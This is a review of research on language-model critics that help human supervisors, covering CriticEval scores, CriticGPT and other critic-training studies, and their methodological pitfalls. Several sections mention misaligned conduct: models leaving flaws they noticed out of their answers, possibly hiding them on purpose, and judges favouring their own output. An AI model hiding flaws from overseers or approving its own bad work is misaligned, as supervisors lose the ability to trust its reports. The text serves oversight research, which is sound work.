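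Other errors are easier to resolve. ErnieBot Pro's average for written correction is 7.98 in one table and 7.60 in another. Its five task grades average 7.60, and 7.98 is its grade for harmlessness, so someone probably copied the wrong number. GPT-4-turbo's written comparisons average 7.89 in the main table, but the nine task grades average 8.04.

The average pass rate for corrections made with the reference feedback is 29.01% in one table and 43.66% in another. Lan and colleagues describe both as averages over the evaluated models, but the two averages can't cover the same set of models. Comparing figures within one table is fairly safe, while a difference between two tables may only reflect which models were included.

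### Later critics

Open models improved quickly. In *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested newer ones on CriticEval while developing a training method called MultiCritique. The last row below comes from the original CriticEval paper.

| Model | Rating answers (correlation × 100) | Written feedback (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 76.09 | 7.90 |
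| Qwen2-72B | 75.44 | 7.83 |
| Llama3-70B | 73.28 | 7.05 |
| MultiCritique 7B, fully trained | 63.28 | 6.07 |
| MultiCritique 7B, first stage only | 58.15 | 5.71 |
| Its starting model | 38.78 | 3.73 |
| Ordinary InternLM2-7B-Chat | 61.88 | 5.02 |

Qwen2-72B scored almost as high as GPT-4-turbo without any special training as a critic. The earlier Qwen-72B scored 50.08 and 5.18 on the development set, which appears to be the set used here.

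MultiCritique starts with 32,100 answers to about 10,700 questions. Four models, including GPT-4, each list the flaws in an answer and give each flaw's location, a description, its severity and a suggested repair. GPT-4 then checks every item and merges the good ones into a single critique. In the first stage of training, a 7-billion-parameter model learns to imitate the merged critiques.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for producing better critiques. To decide which of two critiques is better, the researchers start from GPT-4's checks. They then have four small models each revise the answer eight times with each critique, and keep the pair only if the critique GPT-4 favoured also led to better revisions on average. Without this filter, reinforcement learning lowered the grade for written feedback from 5.71 to 4.84.

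The rise from 3.73 to 6.07 is measured from an unusually weak version of InternLM2-7B-Chat. Compared with the ordinary version, the gain is about one point in written feedback and almost nothing in rating answers. GPT-4 also helped write the training critiques and then graded the results, so some of the gain could come from the model sounding more like GPT-4.

The comparison with older critics is also uneven, because the GPT-4-turbo scores match CriticEval's development set, while the Auto-J and UltraCM scores match its test set. GPT-4-turbo's correlation for rating answers differs by more than 12 points between the two sets, so a table that mixes them can easily mislead.

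Scores for the same model can differ widely between papers. Lan and colleagues' MultiCritique paper gives Llama3-8B a score of 37.20 for rating answers. The CriticEval paper gives 61.34 for a "Llama-3-7B-Chat", presumably the same model, since Llama 3 had no 7-billion version. Adding five worked examples to the prompt lowered that score to 50.11. Anyone testing a new critic should therefore rerun the older models with the same prompts instead of copying their scores from a paper.

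Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, made the quality of the revisions the whole reward. Their critic writes four critiques of an answer, and the model that gave the answer revises it five times using each one. A judge model then compares every revision with the original. The reward for a critique is

reward = (revisions preferred to the original + half the ties) / (all revisions)

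Before this training, critiques from Llama-2-7B did not help the answering models revise their answers. By the same measure, revisions scored 70.8% with its critiques and 72.6% without any critiques. After training, revisions with its critiques scored 81.1%.

Yu and colleagues ran a human evaluation on 200 answers taken from CriticEval and from Lin and colleagues' CriticBench, so their main results aren't CriticEval scores. People preferred critiques from the team's trained Llama-3-8B to those from the ordinary Llama-3-70B in 66.0% of cases, and preferred the larger model's in 15.5%. Their preferences between the revisions based on those critiques were much closer, at 43.0% and 23.5%. People can evidently like a critique much more than its effect on the answer justifies, and a judge model that grades critiques by reading them could make the same mistake.

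CriticEval also left out tool use, a gap its authors acknowledge. An AI agent may call other software to search a database or book a flight, and a supervisor would want a critic to notice when a call goes wrong. *CRITICTOOL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 2,740 examples. The model sees a partly finished task that may contain an error, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist, a wrong input or a failed connection. It has to recognise any error and then correct the call, retry it or move on.

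GPT-4o had the best overall score, 69.01, though it had also generated many of the errors for the test. Qwen2.5-72B was better at detecting errors in the model's own calls (86.14 against 78.71), but GPT-4o was better at identifying the type of error and correcting it. Claude 3.5 also detected more of these errors than GPT-4o, but scored only 55.83 overall because it handled failures in the outside software badly. The detection score is more useful than the overall ranking for a supervisor who only needs a warning.

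## Whether a good score means a useful critic for human supervisors

CriticEval grades critiques without giving them to anyone making a decision. A supervisor needs critiques that help someone fix the answer, or at least judge it correctly. Lan and colleagues checked whether higher-scoring feedback leads to better corrections. Other researchers have given critiques to paid reviewers.

### Do better critiques lead to better corrections?

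Lan and colleagues had two models correct the benchmark's flawed answers, using feedback from three sources.

| Model making the correction | Source of the feedback | Mathematics and code (% that pass) | Other tasks (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-20B | Llama2-70B | 7.15 | 5.71 |
| InternLM2-20B | Itself | 10.33 | 5.80 |
| InternLM2-20B | Reference critiques | 50.50 | 7.48 |
| Llama2-70B | Itself | 5.33 | 5.54 |
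| Llama2-70B | InternLM2-20B | 12.47 | 6.32 |
| Llama2-70B | Reference critiques | 42.34 | 7.11 |

In this table, feedback with a higher grade always leads to better corrections. That's encouraging, but only two models supplied feedback, and for InternLM2-20B the difference between them in mathematics and code is about five items out of roughly 160. The reference critiques improve corrections much more, but GPT-4 saw the correct answers when it drafted those for mathematics and code. Knowing the answer can help a critic point to exactly the right line, and a supervisor's critic usually won't have that help.

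Two of the paper's numbers also look wrong. Llama2-70B's pass rate with the reference critiques is given as 42.34%, but the paper's separate task results list it as 6.67%. If the lower figure is right, Llama2-70B did worse with the reference critiques than with InternLM2-20B's feedback, which breaks the trend. The paper also gives InternLM2-20B's feedback on mathematics and code a grade of 7.53, but the model's other grades imply about 5.0. The number was probably copied from GPT-4-turbo, whose grade for the same tasks is exactly 7.53. Correcting it wouldn't change the order.

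On average across the models Lan and colleagues evaluated, 43.66% of the mathematics and code corrections passed when the models were given the reference feedback, and 13.01% passed when they used feedback they had written themselves. Slightly more, 14.44%, passed when the prompt asked for an improvement without giving any feedback. On the other five tasks, self-written feedback helped a little, raising the average grade from 5.16 to 5.48.

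A bad critique can direct the model to the wrong line, so it makes sense that self-criticism would fail on problems the model can't solve. But the result may not hold for current models.

### People and GPT-4 make different mistakes

Lan and colleagues also had people act as critics on the test set.

| | People | GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Written feedback (1–10) | 5.61 | 7.84 |
| Written comparison (1–10) | 5.22 | 7.89 |
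| Written correction (1–10) | 6.63 | 7.69 |
| Rating answers (correlation × 100) | 67.69 | 63.54 |
| Choosing the better answer (%) | 60.67 | 57.33 |
| Corrections that pass (%) | 75.69 | 69.67 |

People scored higher than GPT-4 wherever a formula computed the score, and lower wherever GPT-4 graded the text. The size of GPT-4's lead is hard to trust because it was grading its own work against references it had drafted. People's lead was small, and in choosing the better answer it amounted to about 15 more correct pairs out of 450.

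GPT-4 did have some basis for its grades, because the annotators' comments were often brief and general, and some tasks needed knowledge that the annotators lacked. Lan and colleagues warn that these annotators don't represent the best that people can do.

Human and GPT-4 feedback had different mixes of faults. Missed errors made up 21.18% of the faults recorded for people and 17.99% of those for GPT-4. False alarms, where the critic calls correct content wrong, made up 11.36% for people and 16.37% for GPT-4. These are shares of each critic's faults, so they don't show how many false alarms either raised per answer. The pattern is still plausible, because a critic who writes less will miss more errors and have fewer chances to be wrong.

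This suggests having the model list possible flaws and a person strike out the false ones, which is usually easier than finding flaws from scratch. CriticEval's reference critiques came from a similar pairing of model and person, but the benchmark fixes their grade at 8, so it can't show how well the pairing worked. It also has no test in which a person reads a model's critique and then judges the answer.

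### Giving critiques to human reviewers

OpenAI researchers had run such a test two years earlier. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise short summaries, each covering one aspect of a story or article. In one example, the summary sets a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique corrects this to a video game. The reviewer can check the correction by reading the story's last words, "Minecraft Steve".

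Reviewers who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than reviewers working alone. But most of the flaws they reported came straight from the model, and many may have been quibbles. The researchers also had people write misleading summaries and record the flaw they had planted. Reviewers who saw critiques found the planted flaw 50% more often, which is better evidence that the critiques were useful.

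In the same study, Saunders and colleagues compared how well models recognise flaws with how well they describe them. The models learned both to say whether a summary had a flaw and to write a critique describing it. A model that is better at the first task can leave flaws it detects out of its critiques, so the reviewer never reads about them. The study found no clear sign that this gap closed as models grew. CriticEval tests similar skills by asking for a score and a written critique, but it measures the scores by correlation and the critiques by a grade, so it can't measure the gap between them.

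McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied a more realistic task, reviewing Python code written by ChatGPT. They trained a critic called CriticGPT from a GPT-4 model. To get code with known flaws, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and describe each one. The contractors also had to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder for models to find.

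Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, reviewed the code and spent about 50 minutes on each item. Raters then compared critiques by people and models without knowing the source of each one. The raters saw a description of the known bug. They agreed with each other more with this description than without it, which supports CriticEval's use of references.

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, and raters preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. They preferred the model critiques 63% of the time on code with natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made itself. These bugs were easier for people to catch, since a person had already caught each one. McAleese and colleagues think some people could beat the models, but the contractors were typical of those who reviewed ChatGPT's training data.

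To form teams of a person and a model, the researchers filled in the review form with CriticGPT's comments and let the contractor edit them. Contractors often kept or deleted comments, and less often added their own. The teams found about as many bugs as the models alone but invented fewer bugs, and they were more thorough than people alone. So the person mostly helped by removing false alarms, as the faults in CriticEval would suggest.

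A critic can often catch more bugs by writing more, at the price of more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues turned this into a setting. Their system generates many possible critiques and picks the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + length bonus × number of passages criticised

A supervisor checking medical software might accept many false alarms to catch one more bug, while one checking a hobby website wouldn't. A single CriticEval score can't show how well a critic would suit each of them.

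The harm from false alarms also depends on how many answers are flawed. Suppose that 50 answers out of 1,000 have a serious flaw, and that a critic catches 80% of them but also objects to 10% of the sound answers. It raises 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones. A supervisor who finds that most alarms are false may stop reading them. Most of CriticEval's answers are flawed, as was most of CriticGPT's training data, so a critic can look better on CriticEval than it would when most answers are sound.

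A mild critique may also fail to change the mind of a reviewer who already thinks an answer is right, and a critique that praises the answer may remove any remaining doubt. *Confirmation bias* concludes from its experiments that oversight methods that withstand this bias are hard to design. It recommends looking separately at cases where the reviewer's first belief was wrong, and checking whether extra time helps or hurts there.

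It also proposes a tougher baseline, open consultancy, in which one AI adviser chooses an answer and argues for it. If critiques don't help reviewers more than this does, there is little reason to add them. Another proposal is to have such an adviser first persuade the reviewer of a wrong answer, then test whether the oversight method can correct the reviewer's mistake. The same approach would suit a test of critics, which could record the reviewer's verdict before and after the critique and count how many wrong verdicts become right and how many right ones become wrong.

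### Critics that train other models

A critic can also supervise a model without a person reading each critique. The model revises its answer in response to the critique, and the result shows whether the critique helped. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a problem with training critics on that result alone.

A 3-billion-parameter critic trained on grade-school mathematics became too cautious when it was rewarded for a correct revised answer. It spoiled fewer right answers but fixed few wrong ones. A second reward gave 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, and 0 for a wrong final answer. The critic trained with this reward fixed more answers but also pushed the model to change right ones. Each reward made the critic better at recognising one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at recognising the other.

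Their solution has two stages. In the first, the critic earns rewards only for judging correctly whether the answer is right. In the second, it also earns rewards for good revisions, with a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage critic. They report that this training improves Qwen2.5-7B by 9.02% on tasks like those in training and by 5.70% on others. The first stage probably matters more to a supervisor, who needs a correct verdict to decide whether to accept or reject an answer. CriticEval's grade for written feedback combines the verdict with the quality of the suggestions.

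A critic may not need to be as capable as the model it criticises. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), small models criticised larger ones, which then revised their answers. On 60 competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B alone got 71.67% right on one attempt, and its critic, Qwen3-1.7B, got 40.00%. With the smaller model's critiques, Qwen3-8B solved two more problems, reaching 75.00%.

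The other tests used Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, with a 3.8-billion-parameter critic. Accuracy rose from 50.51% to 51.99% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 61.61% to 72.11% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions.

The missing comparison is a revision without any critique. In CriticEval, that did slightly better than self-written feedback in mathematics and code, so some of the gain here could come from a second try. Jin and colleagues' test of bad critiques gives a hint. They reused critiques that had turned a right answer wrong, where they could find one, and counted a question as solved if any of 16 attempts was right:

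| | No critique or revision | The weak critic's own critiques | Harmful critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 83.84% | 90.40% | 83.33% |
| IFEval | 77.82% | 90.76% | 87.99% |

On the science questions, harmful critiques wiped out the gain, so the content of the critique seems to matter. On IFEval, even harmful critiques came with a gain of ten points, which suggests that most of the improvement there came from revising at all. (A supervisor would also need some way to pick the right attempt out of 16.)

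Jin and colleagues then trained the larger models to give, without a critique, the answers they would give with a good one. Average accuracy on 121 held-out science questions rose from 38.22% to a peak of 42.67%, but fell to 39.26% by the last round. On IFEval it rose from 61.60% to 68.74%. The training kept a critique only if it led to a correct revision, so someone had to know the right answers. The results are therefore promising for tasks whose answers a computer can check, but weaker evidence for the tasks that oversight researchers worry about most.

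### Critics that stay silent

CriticEval always asks for a critique, but in ordinary use a model may have to notice a problem while doing something else. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,146 flawed questions, most with images. In one question, the user asks about a structure at the base of the skull, but the image is a geometric diagram. GPT-5.2 answered confidently anyway, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed out the mismatch.

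On average, the 14 models objected to only 33.2% of the flawed questions. GPT-5.1 objected to 31.7%, but when it did object, its diagnoses scored highest of any model, at 1.79 out of 2. The largest Qwen3-VL model objected to 60.0%, with a diagnosis score of 1.47. A test like CriticEval, which prompts models directly for flaws, could make GPT-5.1 look like the better critic even though it would leave more problems unmentioned in normal use than the Qwen model.

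This evidence is indirect, because the flaws are in users' questions rather than in another model's answers. The test also has no questions without flaws, so a model that objected to every question would get full marks for detection. Qwen's higher rate could be partly because it objects more readily.

Li and colleagues also compared the written reasoning of five models with their final answers. On average, 46% of the flaws a model identified while reasoning were missing from its answer. The share was 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 68% for Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision, a ByteDance model. The models were about equally good at identifying flaws while reasoning, but differed much more in how often their answers mentioned them.

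Li and colleagues think the models don't tell the user about the flaw because they are trying to comply with the request. That may be right, but a model could also come up with a valid objection and then wrongly reject it, and the counts don't distinguish between these explanations.

CriticEval grades only the final critique, so a critic that noticed a flaw but left it out gets the same grade as one that never noticed it. A supervisor may be able to learn about the omitted flaw by reading the first critic's reasoning or asking it a direct question, but a critic that never noticed the flaw needs more skill. None of these studies gave the critic a reason to hide a flaw, so they can't show how often a model would do so deliberately.

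### Judging its own work

A supervisor may use the same model to write an answer and to criticise it, but language models that act as judges tend to favour their own output.

A critic's bias toward its own answers is worse than random error because the critic would keep approving the same kind of bad answer. CriticEval probably wouldn't reveal this bias. Its test answers came from ten models from 2023, so newer critics are never tested on their own answers, and the scores for older critics don't separate critiques of their own answers from critiques of other models' answers.

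A critic can be useful even when it shares an origin with the model it critiques. McAleese and colleagues started CriticGPT and ChatGPT from the same model, and CriticGPT found many of ChatGPT's bugs, but they had trained CriticGPT specifically to find flaws. Before using a model to check itself, a supervisor could give it pairs of answers in which its own is known to be worse, and compare its choices with those of an unrelated model.

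### Work too hard for reference critiques

CriticEval needs people who can tell whether a reference critique is right. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, propose a test for work that people can't fully check. An answer counts as correct unless a critic can show a specific error in it. People only have to decide whether, for example, a counterexample breaks one step of a proof, without following the whole proof.

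The experiment used eight models and 44 areas of mathematics. Each model wrote one question per area, with an answer, and the other models tried to find a fault in either. If no criticism of the question or its answer held up, the other models answered the question, and the model that wrote it criticised their answers. The two sides could debate a disputed criticism, and then other models voted on it. If the vote wasn't unanimous, people with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science decided. The human work took about 90 hours for 352 questions and 2,464 attempted answers.

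The ranking of models as problem solvers agreed well with their results on existing mathematics competitions. It also hardly changed when a weak model such as GPT-3.5 replaced the human judges. This is good news for oversight because it suggests a judge can settle a narrow dispute about work it couldn't have done itself.

An answer can survive criticism and still be wrong, since every critic may miss the same error. Marro and colleagues checked pairs of surviving answers for contradictions and found them in 160 of 3,779 pairs, or 4.23%. At least one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong. Contradictions were rarer between the strongest models, at no more than 0.4%, but this check can't detect a mistake that both models make, because their answers don't contradict each other.

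The method also doesn't score critics separately. When an answer survives, the result doesn't show whether the question was easy or the critic missed a flaw. Marro and colleagues therefore combine writing hard questions and finding errors into one score. The method works only where a critic can prove an error by pointing to a small part of the answer, so it suits mathematics and code much better than a policy recommendation, where the main flaw may be something the answer never considers.
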